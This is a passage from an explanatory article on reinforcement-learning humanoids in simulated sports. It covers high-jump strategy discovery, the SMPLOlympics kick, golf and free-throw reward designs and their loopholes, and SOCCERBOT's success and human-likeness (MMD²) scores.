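Touching the bar at all counts as a failure, which is slightly stricter than real competition, where a jumper may brush the bar as long as it stays up. The one-legged take-off is a real competition rule. It rules out a standing jump from both feet, and the jumper must turn the run-up into upward motion mostly with one hip, knee and ankle.

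The reward is sparse, meaning the jumper receives it only for completing the task. Clearing the bar by a metre earns no more than clearing it by a centimetre, so the jumper has no incentive to go needlessly high. The sparse reward also removes the loopholes in the SMPLOlympics reward.

Yin and colleagues warn that a dense reward, given at every step for the body's height, could teach the character to jump high on the spot instead of crossing the bar. They offer this as an argument for their design, not as an experimental result. A reward for height only near the bar can get the body over, as it did for the PPO jumper in SMPLOlympics, but it gave that jumper no reason to move like an athlete.

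With a sparse reward, an untrained humanoid never clears a high bar, so every attempt earns zero and the algorithm has no successful jumps to reinforce. Yin and colleagues solve this with a curriculum that raises the bar once the policy earns enough reward at the current height. The curriculum also forces the policy to jump higher, which the reward alone does not, because a jump that was good enough at 1.2 metres fails at 1.3. The best height for each technique is the highest bar the policy had mastered when progress stopped.

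### The strength of a take-off leg

Yin and colleagues took their torque limits for the hips, knees and ankles from biomechanical estimates that Okuyama, Ae and Yokozawa made in 2003 for the take-off leg in a Fosbury flop. Yin's paper does not print the values, but later measurements give an idea of their likely size. In *Different Effects of Approach Length on Sagittal and Frontal Joint Kinetics*, Sado, Yoshioka and Fukashiro recorded one-legged jumps for height by ten male jumpers, after approaches of one, three, five and seven steps. Approach length had no clear effect on hip extension torque, which stayed between 3.18 and 3.41 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight, or about 220 to 240 newton-metres for a 70-kilogram athlete.

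SMPLOlympics allows 500 newton-metres at every joint, roughly twice as much as these jumpers produced at one of the strongest joints in the body. Sado and colleagues also found that the sideways torque at the hip, which moves the thigh outwards or keeps the pelvis level over the standing leg, rose from 1.84 to 2.62 newton-metres per kilogram as the approach grew longer. The demands on a high jumper's hip therefore differ by direction, which a single limit for all three axes cannot reflect, even if it is realistic for one of them.

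A torque limit also leaves out speed. The power of a joint is its torque multiplied by the speed at which it turns:

$$P = \tau\,\omega$$

A joint exerting 240 newton-metres delivers 1,200 watts when it turns at 5 radians a second and 2,400 watts at 10. Human muscles produce less force as they shorten faster, but a simulated joint with a fixed torque limit can exert the same torque at both speeds. It may therefore produce more power than a human joint even if it never exceeds human torque.

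The difference between limiting joint torque and limiting joint power matters for the high jump in particular. *Joint kinetic demand for performance in high jump* measured 16 male high jumpers with personal bests between 1.90 and 2.35 metres. At the knee, flight height correlated more strongly with peak power (r = 0.70) than with peak torque (r = 0.52). At the hip, it correlated significantly with peak torque (r = 0.62) but not with peak power (r = 0.36). These results suggest that a realistic torque limit would restrain a simulated hip better than a simulated knee, although correlations across 16 athletes do not prove that more knee power causes higher jumps.

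The heights that Yin and colleagues report are nevertheless well within human range. Suppose that the jumper's centre of mass is 1.1 metres up at take-off and reaches the height of the bar at its peak. Clearing 2.00 metres then takes an upward speed of

$$v_z = \sqrt{2 \times 9.81 \times 0.9} \approx 4.2\ \text{m/s}$$

The world-championship finalists that Nicholson and colleagues measured left the ground at 4.62 metres a second, while the PPO-trained body in SMPLOlympics needed about 7.8. Torque limits may not explain all of this difference, because the jumpers of Yin and colleagues also had a human run-up, which set much of their speed before the jump began.

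### From a target pose to a torque

As in SMPLOlympics, the policy outputs target poses for the joint controllers. In *Motor Control and Strategy Discovery for Physically Simulated Characters*, a master's thesis that includes the high-jump work, Yin (2021) explains a weakness of the usual spring-and-damper controller. The controller calculates the torque from the joint's current angle and speed, and the simulator applies that torque for a whole time step. If the spring is stiff and the step is long, the joint overshoots its target, the next correction is larger still, and the simulation becomes unstable.

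A stable version of the controller uses a prediction of where the joint will be at the end of the step. For a joint with angle $q_n$, speed $\dot q_n$, acceleration $\ddot q_n$ and next target angle $\bar q_{n+1}$, the torque is

$$\tau_n = -k_p\,(q_n + \Delta t\,\dot q_n - \bar q_{n+1}) - k_d\,(\dot q_n + \Delta t\,\ddot q_n)$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time step, $k_p$ sets the stiffness of the spring, and $k_d$ sets the strength of the damping. A joint's acceleration depends on its own torque and, through the skeleton, on the torques at all the other joints, so the simulator must solve for them together. The usual method takes time that grows with the cube of the number of joint axes. Yin found a method that takes time proportional to that number, and the resulting controller stayed stable on a running humanoid with only 30 time steps a second.

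### Success multiplied by style

The reward for a high jump is a product. One part concerns the task and the other concerns the naturalness of the poses:

$$r = r_{\text{complete}} \cdot r_\omega \cdot r_{\text{safety}} \cdot r_{\text{natural}}$$

The first factor is 1 for clearing the bar and 0 for failing. The second, $r_\omega = \exp(-0.02\,\lVert\omega\rVert)$, falls as the pelvis spins faster and is about 0.88 at one full turn a second. The third is 0.7 for landing head first and 1 otherwise. The last depends on how far the policy departs from the poses in the human model and drops to zero at a maximum departure that the designers chose.

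AMP adds its two rewards, so a policy could earn reward by standing still. The high jump reward multiplies its factors, so a failed attempt earns zero however natural it looks. A successful jump that spins once a second, ends head first and loses a quarter of its reward for unnatural poses still earns $0.88 \times 0.7 \times 0.75 \approx 0.46$. Any successful jump therefore earns more than any failed one, and the style factors only affect which successful jumps the policy prefers.

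The formula penalizes spin and landing on the head. People avoid these movements because they are frightening and dangerous, but a simulated body cannot be hurt, so without a penalty a dive that ends on the head would score as well as any other landing. At 0.7, the penalty discourages head landings without treating them as failures, and the policy may still use one if it cannot find another way over a high bar.

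### Thirteen numbers for a human pose

The model of human poses is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns a pose $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into a pose $\hat{x}$. Training usually minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

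The first term penalises errors in the restored pose. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that codes between those of known poses also tend to decode into plausible poses. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Yin and colleagues trained their model on about 20,000 motion-capture poses from activities ranging from walking and running to breakdancing, flips and martial arts. None of the poses came from a high jump. The code has only 13 numbers, too few to describe every joint separately, so the networks depend on regularities in how people arrange their bodies, such as the way the arms and legs balance each other in a stride. This makes combinations of joint angles that never occur in the data hard to express.

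The policy chooses a code at each control step, and the decoder turns it into a full pose. Because no code may give exactly the pose that a difficult jump needs, the policy can also add a correction to each joint:

$$p_t = \mathcal{D}(z_t) + p^{\text{offset}}_t$$

Unlimited corrections would let the policy ignore the human poses altogether, so the naturalness factor makes them costly:

$$r_{\text{natural}} = 1 - \mathrm{clip}\left(\left(\frac{\lVert p^{\text{offset}} \rVert_1}{c_{\text{offset}}}\right)^2,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

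The numerator is the sum of the absolute values of the corrections, averaged over the attempt, and $c_{\text{offset}}$ is the maximum allowed. Corrections at half the maximum reduce the reward by a quarter, while those at a tenth of it reduce it by only 1 per cent. Yin and colleagues summed absolute values instead of squares to encourage the policy to correct a few joints and leave the others as the decoder set them.

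The pose model captures less about human movement than PULSE does. PULSE learned from sequences, so its decoder captures how one moment leads to the next, while the pose model treats every frame separately. A policy could therefore move between two human poses faster than any person could, or combine poses in an order that makes no sense as a movement, without being penalized. The decoded pose is also only a target for the joints, and gravity, momentum and the torque limits determine the pose the body actually reaches. On the other hand, a model without sequences cannot supply a finished technique, so the policy had to learn the timing of a flop or a straddle through training.

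### The run-up and the search for a take-off

Each jump has two phases with separate policies. The first policy performs the run-up by imitating a single recorded clip and learns to finish in a specified take-off state, midway through the last contact with the ground. The second policy takes over from that state, pushes off, crosses the bar and prepares for the landing.

The handover leaves the jump policy very little time on the ground. Nicholson and colleagues measured a contact of 0.17 seconds, half of which is less than a tenth of a second. If the simulated contact is about as long, nearly all of the humanoid's forward speed and spin is already set when the jump policy takes over. The policy can control how hard the humanoid pushes and how its body is arranged in the air, but it cannot change the approach. Several researchers cited by Nicholson and colleagues call the take-off the most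 important phase of the high jump, which supports treating this moment as decisive.

Yin and colleagues use this dependence to find new techniques. They describe the take-off state with a few numbers, including how the body is rotating and its direction relative to the bar, and train a new jump for each combination they try. Each training run takes hours, so testing many combinations at random would be too slow.

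The first stage uses Bayesian diversity search. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials completed so far and uses it to choose the next trial, usually the one most likely to give a better score. Diversity search instead chooses the take-off that seems most likely to lead to a jump unlike those already found. A second stage keeps a take-off from the first and multiplies the reward by an extra factor, which is larger when the new policy's poses differ from those of earlier policies. This can produce different jumps from the same approach.

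The researchers chose by hand the features that determine whether two jumps count as different strategies. Jumps that differ only in other ways, such as the use of the arms, may count as the same, so the variety that the search finds depends partly on this choice.

The recorded run-up also brings human technique into the jump, because it is curved like a modern high jumper's. *Why do high jumpers use a curved approach?* (Tan and Yeadon, 2005) notes that all elite jumpers combined the flop with a curved approach, although researchers did not agree on why it helped. The paper investigates how the curve contributes to the somersault rotation that carries the body over the bar. A simulated jumper that starts from such a run-up does not need to discover this part of good technique. The search can change the rotation and direction at take-off, but it starts from the recorded human movement.

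### Eight ways over the bar

The two stages produced eight high-jump strategies. The best known of them, with the greatest height that each cleared, are these:

- Fosbury flop, 200 cm: the jumper crosses face up with the back arched.
- Western roll, 195 cm: the jumper takes off from the leg nearer the bar and rolls over it on one side, with that leg tucked in.
- Straddle, 190 cm: the jumper also takes off from the nearer leg but crosses face down, with one leg going over after the other as the body rotates around the bar.

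Elsewhere, the paper also gives 195 centimetres for the straddle, so the straddle may have equalled the western roll. A front kick, which leads with a leg swung up in front of the body, cleared 180 centimetres, and a side jump cleared only 110. The other three strategies cleared heights between those two: a second form of the western roll, a side dive and the scissors kick, in which the jumper stays fairly upright and swings the legs over the bar one after the other.

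The front kick, side dive and side jump are descriptions more than established techniques, but the rest belong to the sport's history. Ranked by the height they cleared in simulation, these roughly follow the order in which high jumpers adopted them. The scissors cleared less than the straddle and the better western roll, and the flop cleared the most. In the sport, the scissors came before the western roll and the straddle, and the flop replaced the straddle.

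That agreement is encouraging, but only 10 centimetres separate the top three techniques, and the two figures for the straddle differ by 5 centimetres. The heights also depend on the take-off state that the search happened to produce, and another take-off might put the straddle first. The 90-centimetre gap between the flop and the side jump is much harder to explain this way.

The PULSE jumper in SMPLOlympics also learned the flop, so the technique has now appeared in two quite different systems. Luo and colleagues suspected that breakdance recordings had supplied the necessary movements. That explanation remains possible here, because the pose model's data also included breakdancing. However, the jump itself does not require recorded sequences of movement, since individual poses, a human run-up and a suitable take-off were enough. Neither the rules nor the strength limits force a jumper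 to use the flop, because training with different take-offs produced other successful techniques.

### A weak leg, a stiff spine and a landing on the feet

Yin and colleagues then changed the jumper's body or the rules and trained again:

| Change | Starting point | Best height before | Best height after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off leg at 60% strength | Fosbury flop | 200 cm | 160 cm |
| Spine unable to arch backwards | Fosbury flop | 200 cm | 150 cm |
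| Landing on the feet required | Front kick | 180 cm | 120 cm |

The weaker leg gives the clearest evidence about strength. Under the earlier assumptions about the centre of mass, a 2.00-metre jump requires a rise of 90 centimetres and a 1.60-metre jump requires 50, so reducing strength to 60 per cent reduced the rise to about 56 per cent. How closely these percentages match depends on where the centre of mass starts, but the weaker jumper rises less in any case. In this set-up, torque limits determine how high the jumper goes, but they seem to have less influence on style, because the weaker jumper still performed a flop.

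Stiffening the spine lowered the jump by 50 centimetres, more than expected from geometry alone. Arching lets the centre of mass pass lower relative to the bar, but a straight body lying flat over the bar needs its centre of mass only about half the thickness of the trunk above it. The lost arch therefore accounts for perhaps 10 or 20 centimetres. The spine may also contribute to the take-off, or help the hips and legs clear the bar at different moments. Training may also have found a poor solution for the changed body.

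Requiring the front kick to end on the feet lowered its height by 60 centimetres, or a third. A jumper who may fall onto a soft mat can use the whole flight to lift the body over the bar, while one who has to land standing must also bring the legs back underneath in time. Of the three changes, this one reduces the height most, although it alters only what counts as an acceptable jump. A rule about the landing can therefore affect which techniques are worth using even though it doesn't restrict how the jumper crosses the bar.

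### The same jump without human poses

The most useful experiment for studying unnatural technique removed the pose model. The policy chose the joints' target angles directly, with no human poses to start from and no penalty for departing from them. The jumper could still clear the bar, but its poses looked less natural.

The wall, the one-legged take-off, the sparse reward and the human limits on leg torque did not together produce natural movement, even with a run-up copied from a person and penalties for spinning and for landing on the head. Many arrangements of the arms, trunk and free leg can get a body over a bar, and none of these conditions distinguishes the human ones from the others.

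The result is narrower than it may appear, because "less natural" describes the poses, and a jumper with awkward arms can still perform a flop. The remaining conditions may well have kept the overall movement within the range that people use, while the pose model improved the details. But the study does not separate the effects of those conditions. It never gives the jumper stronger legs with everything else unchanged, replaces the wall with an ordinary bar, or lets the policy learn its own run-up. Leg strength, the wall and the run-up could each explain much of the difference from SMPLOlympics.

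*Evaluation of a torque-driven model of jumping for height* tested strength limits by modelling one elite male high jumper as eight body segments and adjusting the timing of his joint torques to match a recorded take-off. The model came within 6.6 per cent of the recording, so a body driven by joint torques can reproduce a human take-off quite closely. But the researchers chose the timing to fit the recording and kept the joints within anatomical limits at take-off, so the result does not show that a search for height alone would produce the same movement.

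Yin and colleagues judged naturalness from images and video, including a visual comparison with jumps captured from a human athlete. "Without motion examples" means that the system was given no recording of how to cross a bar. It still used human movement data, including the 20,000 poses and the recorded run-up.

Other researchers can examine the set-up because the code and the trained pose model are public. However, in the notes published with the code (arpspoof, 2021, *Discovering Diverse Athletic Jumping Strategies*), the developers warn that newer versions of the compiler or the operating system appeared to cause large numerical errors. They had not found the source of these errors, and they recommend using an older compiler or Windows. Anyone who repeats the experiment and gets a different technique would first have to check that the simulator still computes the same physics.

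## Penalty kick, golf and free throw in SMPLOlympics

A high jumper earns its reward by moving its own body. In a penalty kick, a golf shot or a free throw, the score depends on where a ball goes. A policy can collect part of the reward before it has learned to send the ball anywhere, or it can move the ball with the wrong part of the body. *SMPLOlympics* gives these results:

| Method | Penalty kick, success | Penalty kick, error | Golf, club hits ball | Golf, error | Free throw, success |
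|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | – | 0% | – | 91.4% |
| AMP | 0% | – | 100% | 1.43 m | 0% |
| PULSE | 76.6% | 0.25 m | 99.9% | 1.29 m | 85.6% |
| PULSE+AMP | 27.5% | 0.27 m | 99.9% | 2.18 m | 89.8% |

The error is the average distance between the target and where the ball lands. PPO failed completely at the penalty kick and golf but had the highest success rate in the free throw.

### A player that stops at the ball

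The simulated player starts one metre behind the ball, which lies 12 metres from the goal line. The player has to hit a random target inside a goal 4 metres wide and 2 metres high. The paper gives the ball's diameter as 11.5 centimetres, about half that of a real football. This figure may actually be the radius, but if it is correct, the ball would be harder to hit by chance.

The reward has two stages, which depend on whether the ball has moved closer to the target since the previous step:

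$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.4\,r^{\text{approach}} - c & \text{if the ball is no closer} \\ 0.1\,r^{\text{ball}} + 0.1\,r^{\text{speed}} + 0.8\,r^{\text{landing}} - c & \text{if the ball is closer} \end{cases}$$

Here $r^{\text{approach}}$ is how much closer the player got to the ball during the step, and $r^{\text{ball}}$ is how much closer the ball got to the target. The other two positive terms reward the ball's speed towards the target and a predicted landing point near it. The penalty $c$ applies whenever the player's pelvis is past the ball's starting point. Luo and colleagues added it to discourage players from dribbling the ball to the goal. They do not give its size.

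If $d_0$ is the player's distance from the ball at the start and $d_T$ the distance when it stops, the approach rewards add up to

$$0.4 \sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_{t-1} - d_t) = 0.4\,(d_0 - d_T)$$

For a ball one metre away, the player can earn at most about 0.4 points in total, whatever route it takes. Pacing back and forth gains nothing, because stepping back loses the points that stepping forward earned. The formula measures distance in three dimensions from the pelvis, so a player that stays upright would earn only about 0.18 and could earn more by crouching.

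A good kick yields far more reward than the approach. If the landing term can reach 1, as the similar term in golf does, and the ball takes one second to reach the goal, the landing term adds up to 0.8 points at each of 30 steps, or 24 points in total, sixty times the reward for the approach. PPO therefore cannot be failing because the reward favors standing by the ball over scoring.

The difficulty is getting from approaching the ball to kicking it. A player that has stopped just short of the ball has collected all the approach reward it can. It incurs the penalty if it walks on and loses reward if it retreats. To kick, it has to balance on one leg and swing the other hard in the right direction. Small random changes to 69 joint targets are unlikely to produce that movement, and much more likely to make the player stumble forwards past the ball's starting point.

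The size of the penalty affects how often a kick must succeed to be worth trying. Suppose a successful kick earns 24 points and a failed one leaves the player beyond the starting point for one second, or 30 steps. With a penalty of 1 point per step, the player would lose 30 points for a failure, so it would gain from trying only if it succeeded more than 56 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold would be 11 per cent. An untrained player would probably fall short of either figure, so stopping at the ball is a stable solution, although a very poor one.

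The penalty may also lower the reward for good kicks. It applies in both stages of the reward, even after the ball is flying towards the target, and a human player's follow-through often carries the body past the spot. The formula thus favours kicks that keep the player behind the ball.

This is how PPO came to exploit the approach term. The project page, *HumanoidOlympics*, also attributes this to the difficulty of learning contact with objects from scratch. It lists a video of PPO taking a penalty kick with the body of the Unitree G1 robot, but gives no score. If that policy kicks properly, a different body and control rate may be enough for PPO to learn the kick.

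PULSE trained with the same reward and penalty and scored in 76.6 per cent of trials, so the reward contains enough information to learn a kick. PPO had no way to try one, whereas PULSE explores with coordinated steps and swings, some of which can send the ball forwards early in training.

### Clips of running and dribbling

AMP never scored a penalty either. With task and style weighted equally, the whole walk to the ball is worth at most 0.2 points, while a single step of perfectly human-like movement is worth 0.5. AMP also has a general weakness that matters for kicking. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for training simulated bodies to imitate motion, warns that AMP gets stuck in local optima more readily than methods that track a recording, especially for highly dynamic movements.

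More surprisingly, the style reward also worsened the performance of PULSE, which could already kick. Its success rate fell from 76.6 to 27.5 per cent, while its average error rose only from 0.25 to 0.27 metres. If that average covers only successful kicks, as the blank entries for PPO and AMP suggest, PULSE+AMP's successful kicks were nearly as accurate as PULSE's.

Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to the human recordings for the penalty kick, which also contained running and dribbling, both easier for the policy to learn than a shot. The discriminator should score a convincing stride as highly as a convincing kick. Since a kick lasts only a fraction of a second, the simulated player can collect style reward for longer by running until the episode ends.

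Dribbling makes the conflict worse because the task reward penalises the player for moving past the ball's starting point. Imitating the dribbling clips therefore increases the style reward but reduces the task reward. Luo and colleagues conclude that clips for AMP should show only the movement the task needs, such as a swing, because otherwise the style reward can outweigh the task reward.

SMPLOlympics did not train the penalty kick again with the running and dribbling removed, so its explanation remains untested in the one case where the paper uses it. The explanation is still more plausible than the idea that human clips harm any task that involves hitting a ball, because in golf PULSE+AMP hit the ball as reliably as PULSE.

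Later work on robots gives the explanation some support. In *SkillX*, Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained one soccer policy with a separate discriminator for each skill, because they expected a shared discriminator to give ambiguous guidance about style. Without the separate discriminators, success at dribbling and then shooting fell from 88.0 to 79.5 per cent. On a longer sequence that began with trapping the ball, it fell only from 81.7 to 79.3 per cent, which could be chance in 1,000 trials. In *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), a robot learns to dodge with four discriminators, one for each direction, each trained only on clips of dodges in that direction.

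These systems suggest that a designer can keep off-task clips, such as running and dribbling, in the training data, but must tell the policy which skill to perform and compare its movement only with clips of that skill. The loss in *SkillX* was 8.5 percentage points, much smaller than the 49 points that PULSE lost on the penalty kick. The systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but mixed clips may not account for all of PULSE's loss.

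### A golf shot with the pelvis

The golfer's club is 1.14 metres long, and its head is a box measuring 5 by 2.5 by 2 centimetres. The target lies up to 20 metres to the golfer's left, across ground with waves half a metre in amplitude, and the policy receives a height map of this terrain. Four terms with equal weights make up the reward:

- progress: the distance by which the ball has moved closer to the target during the step, up to one metre
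- club: $\exp(-100\,d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between club and ball, and a constant 1 once they have touched
- position: $\exp(-0.1\,D^2)$, where $D$ is the ball's distance from the target
- landing: the same formula as for position, with the ball's predicted landing point in place of its current position.

Of the reward's four terms, only the club term depends on how the golfer moves the ball. The other three reward where the ball is or where it is going, regardless of whether a club, a foot or a hip sent it there. When the ball lies on the target, the position and landing terms together give 2 points a step. Contact with the club adds 1 more, so a golfer that gets the ball to the target without the club still earns two-thirds of the full amount while the episode lasts.

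Random movement is also unlikely to earn much from the club term. The term gives 0.37 points a step when the club is 10 centimetres from the ball, 0.02 at 20 centimetres, and practically nothing at 30 centimetres. A golfer whose random movements keep the club half a metre away gets no signal to move it closer.

PPO learned to hit the golf ball with the block that represents the pelvis, according to the *HumanoidOlympics* page. The club did not touch the ball in any of the 1,000 trials. The pelvis is much larger than the club head and the policy controls it more directly, so it may have been the first part to send the ball towards the target during training. PPO would then have reinforced the movement. Luo and colleagues do not report how close to the target these shots came.

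Several termination rules should have prevented this. An episode ends if the ball has not touched the club within two seconds, if the ball comes too close to the body, if it moves backwards, or if the golfer falls. A standing golfer's pelvis is almost a metre above the ground, so a golfer that reaches a ball on the ground with its pelvis must also be close to falling.

But ending an episode does not take back the reward already earned. If the pelvis sends the ball off after half a second, 45 steps remain before the two-second limit. At up to 2 points a step, these could earn as much as 90 points with a target close by. The rule about the ball's distance from the body may end the episode much sooner, but the paper does not specify how the simulator measures that distance or what it counts as too close. Even then, a push may earn something before the episode ends, because the landing term responds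 to the ball's new speed as soon as it moves. The episode also ends after two seconds if the golfer misses the ball, and with a distant target it has earned almost nothing by then, so a policy that has never used the club does better with the pelvis shot.

A termination rule therefore works as a deterrent only if the policy has already learned a more rewarding way to use the remaining time. A more direct solution is to make the reward depend on what touched the ball. For soccer matches, Luo and colleagues cancel the rewards for moving the ball towards the goal when the player is more than half a metre from the ball. This ties the reward more closely to the player, but not to its foot, and it also withholds most of the reward for a long shot. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots*, use a stricter rule. Their robot receives a large reward for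 contact only if the first touch comes from the designated striking foot, and the rewards for the ball's speed and direction apply only after such a touch, so a push with the pelvis would earn none of these rewards.

The other three methods all learned to use the club. AMP hit the ball every time and landed it an average of 1.43 metres from the target. According to the project page, it did so by optimising the task reward and ignoring the style reward, so it did not swing like a golfer. In the penalty kick it had the opposite problem, with style dominating the task. Both events weight the two rewards equally, so the size of the task rewards can explain the difference. After weighting, a player earns up to 1.5 points a step when the golf ball is near the target, three times the largest possible style reward. In the penalty kick, a player that has not yet kicked earns almost nothing from the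 task.

AMP always hit the ball with the club and PPO never did, even though both use the same body, joint targets and task reward. The golf clips may have helped early in training by rewarding an upright body and a swinging arm, which would bring the club near the ball. The policy could then have lost the human style once it had found the club reward. AMP may also have had a lucky start, since only one result is reported for each method.

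PULSE produced human-like shots and the smallest error, 1.29 metres. PULSE+AMP looked more like golf, because the clips gave its discriminator examples of a proper swing, but the style reward raised the error to 2.18 metres. In the penalty kick, the style reward did not make the technique more recognisable.

### PPO's 91.4 per cent at the free throw

In the free throw, the player stands 4.5 metres from a hoop 3 metres high, and the ball starts between its hands. The player does not have to find the ball before learning to throw it, so its first arm movements already change the ball's speed and therefore the reward. This could explain why PPO succeeded at this task but failed at the other two, even though the body with fingers has more than twice as many joint axes to control.

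The reward contains no term for the throwing movement. One term compares the ball's velocity $v$ with a desired velocity $v^*$:

$$r^{\text{velocity}} = \exp(-0.1\,\lVert v - v^* \rVert^2)$$

A second term rewards velocity towards the hoop, and a successful throw earns a single bonus. The task prohibits touching the ball with the foot, but the paper mentions no rule against pushing it with the forearms, chest or head.

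The desired velocity does not correspond to a normal free throw either. With $\Delta z$ as the height of the hoop above the ball and $\Delta x$ as the horizontal distance, the designers use

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\Delta z}{g}}, \qquad v^*_x = \frac{\Delta x}{T}, \qquad v^*_z = \frac{\Delta z + \tfrac{1}{2} g T^2}{T}$$

The paper prints the height difference in $v^*_z$ with the opposite sign, which would give an upward speed of zero. With the sign corrected, the target velocity for a ball held 1.5 metres up is 8.1 metres a second forwards and 5.4 upwards, a release angle of about 34 degrees. The ball would reach the height of the hoop at the top of its flight, when it is moving horizontally and cannot drop through. A throw released at 50 degrees could come down into the hoop, but would earn only about 0.37 of a possible 1 from the velocity term at release. The reward therefore favours a flatter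 throw than most players would choose, although the bonus still depends on the ball going in.

The sources conflict on how well PPO performed. In the paper's results, PPO has a success rate of 91.4 per cent, slightly above PULSE+AMP and clearly above PULSE. But in the text, Luo and colleagues write that only PULSE and PULSE+AMP solved the penalty kick, golf and the free throw "effectively and consistently". According to captions on the project page, PPO and AMP both failed to learn a proper free-throw motion. The older *SMPLOlympics* page has the same caption, so Luo and colleagues did not add it as a correction when they renamed the collection.

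These statements are compatible if "solved" and "proper" refer to technique as well as success. PPO would then have got the ball through the hoop with a movement that did not resemble a free throw. The golf results support this reading. AMP's club hit the ball in every trial, but Luo and colleagues still did not count AMP among the methods that solved the task, presumably because its swing did not follow the human style.

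The wording of the captions suggests the opposite. The penalty kick caption repeats the sentence about PPO and AMP, including the words "free throw", and both methods failed completely at the penalty kick. The authors may have copied the sentence from one caption to the other without considering whether it described a poor technique or a missed shot. The table may also contain an error.

The free throw is therefore weak evidence for unnatural technique. If the table is right, a humanoid trained with PPO can learn to score without human motion data when the ball starts in its hands. Neither the paper nor the project page describes how it moved the ball, so the result can't be cited as a specific strange movement, as the pelvis shot can. The project page's video of the PPO free throw would show the movement, and new trials with the paper's code could test the success rate.

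## Soccer skills scored for success and for likeness to human motion

A success rate doesn't show how the ball reached the target, which is why PPO's free throws are so hard to interpret. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints, to kick, dribble, trap the ball (stop an incoming pass) and move without it. They compared their own system, SOCCERBOT, with PPO, AMP and two other methods, measuring both success rate and how far each method's movements were from recordings of human players.

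A command specifies which skill the robot should perform and, for kicking and dribbling, the ball's target speed and direction. For each method, the robot attempted each skill in 2,500 episodes. An attempt succeeds only if the robot meets the condition for that skill without falling.

### Three stages from human clips to a kick

SOCCERBOT applies the PULSE approach to a robot. In the first stage, software fits recordings of soccer players to the G1's proportions. This can leave feet sliding over the ground or poses that the robot could not hold, so Shao and colleagues test every clip with an existing imitation policy in the simulator and discard the segments that it cannot follow within the robot's torque limits. A new policy, the teacher, then learns to imitate the remaining motion, about 2.5 hours in total.

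The second stage distils the teacher into an encoder, a prior and a decoder, as in PULSE, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat a_t - a_t^\star \rVert^2 + \beta_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p) + \beta_{\text{sm}} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_{t-1} \rVert^2\right]$$

The first term is the gap between the decoder's joint targets $\hat a_t$ and the teacher's $a_t^\star$. The second pulls the encoder's distribution of codes $q$ towards the prior's distribution $p$. The third penalises sudden changes in the encoder's average code $\mu_t$, which makes the movement smoother.

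In the third stage, PPO trains one policy for all four skills. Again as in PULSE, the policy corrects the code that the frozen prior outputs, but here it is penalized when its average correction to any number in the code is above 1 or below −1. This keeps the policy close to movements that are likely under the prior.

Shao and colleagues also begin 30 per cent of training episodes where another skill ended, so a kick may start from the last posture of a dribble. They call this transition state initialization (TSI).

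### A distance between two sets of movements

The measure of human-likeness is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD². According to *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), Gretton and colleagues introduced the maximum mean discrepancy in 2012 for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. It requires a kernel $k$, a function that scores the similarity of two items. If $x$ and $x'$ are movements of the policy and $y$ and $y'$ are human movements, then

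$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. A common kernel is the Gaussian:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

*Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) explains that, with this kernel, MMD² is zero only when the two distributions match. The constant $\sigma$ sets how far apart two movements can be and still count as similar.

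Suppose the only feature is how far the trunk leans forward, the human clips show leans of 0 and 10 degrees, and $\sigma$ is 10 degrees. Equal leans have a similarity of 1, and leans that differ by 10, 20 or 30 degrees have similarities of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives the simplest estimate alongside the definition. This estimate also compares each item with itself, so the average similarity within the human set is $(1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803$.

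A policy that leans by 20 and 30 degrees has the same similarity within its own set. The four comparisons between the sets average $(0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222$, so

$$\text{MMD}^2 = 0.803 + 0.803 - 2 \times 0.222 = 1.16$$

A policy that leans by 10 and 20 degrees scores 0.43, and one that leans by 0 and 10 scores 0. (An unbiased estimate leaves out the comparisons of items with themselves and can fall slightly below zero.)

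The value depends heavily on the kernel. With $\sigma$ at 30 degrees, the policy that leans by 20 and 30 degrees scores 0.37 instead of 1.16, although its movements are the same. Shao and colleagues do not state their kernel or which movement features they compare. Readers can therefore use the scores to rank the methods against one set of clips, but cannot interpret a value such as 0.226 on its own.

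The measure also compares whole collections of movement, so a robot that kicked exactly like a person, but more often than the people in the clips, would still score above zero.

### No method leads on both counts

ASE, or adversarial skill embeddings, first uses a discriminator to train a controller that turns codes into a range of human-like skills, then trains a second policy to choose among the codes. LATENT, from work on robot tennis, also acts through a latent space learned from human motion. The last two rows of the table are versions of SOCCERBOT, each with one part removed.

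| Method | Kicking | Dribbling | Trapping | Moving | MMD² from training clips | MMD² from unseen clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 93.96% | 0% | 94.64% | 99.96% | 0.328 | 0.575 |
| AMP | 87.48% | 46.36% | 23.08% | 99.96% | 0.170 | 0.308 |
| ASE | 0% | 0% | 49.24% | 58.60% | 0.292 | 0.409 |
| LATENT | 91.00% | 85.24% | 85.92% | 100% | 0.231 | 0.603 |
| SOCCERBOT | 97.04% | 89.88% | 83.08% | 100% | 0.226 | 0.554 |
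| SOCCERBOT without prior | 94.40% | 89.48% | 94.00% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.582 |
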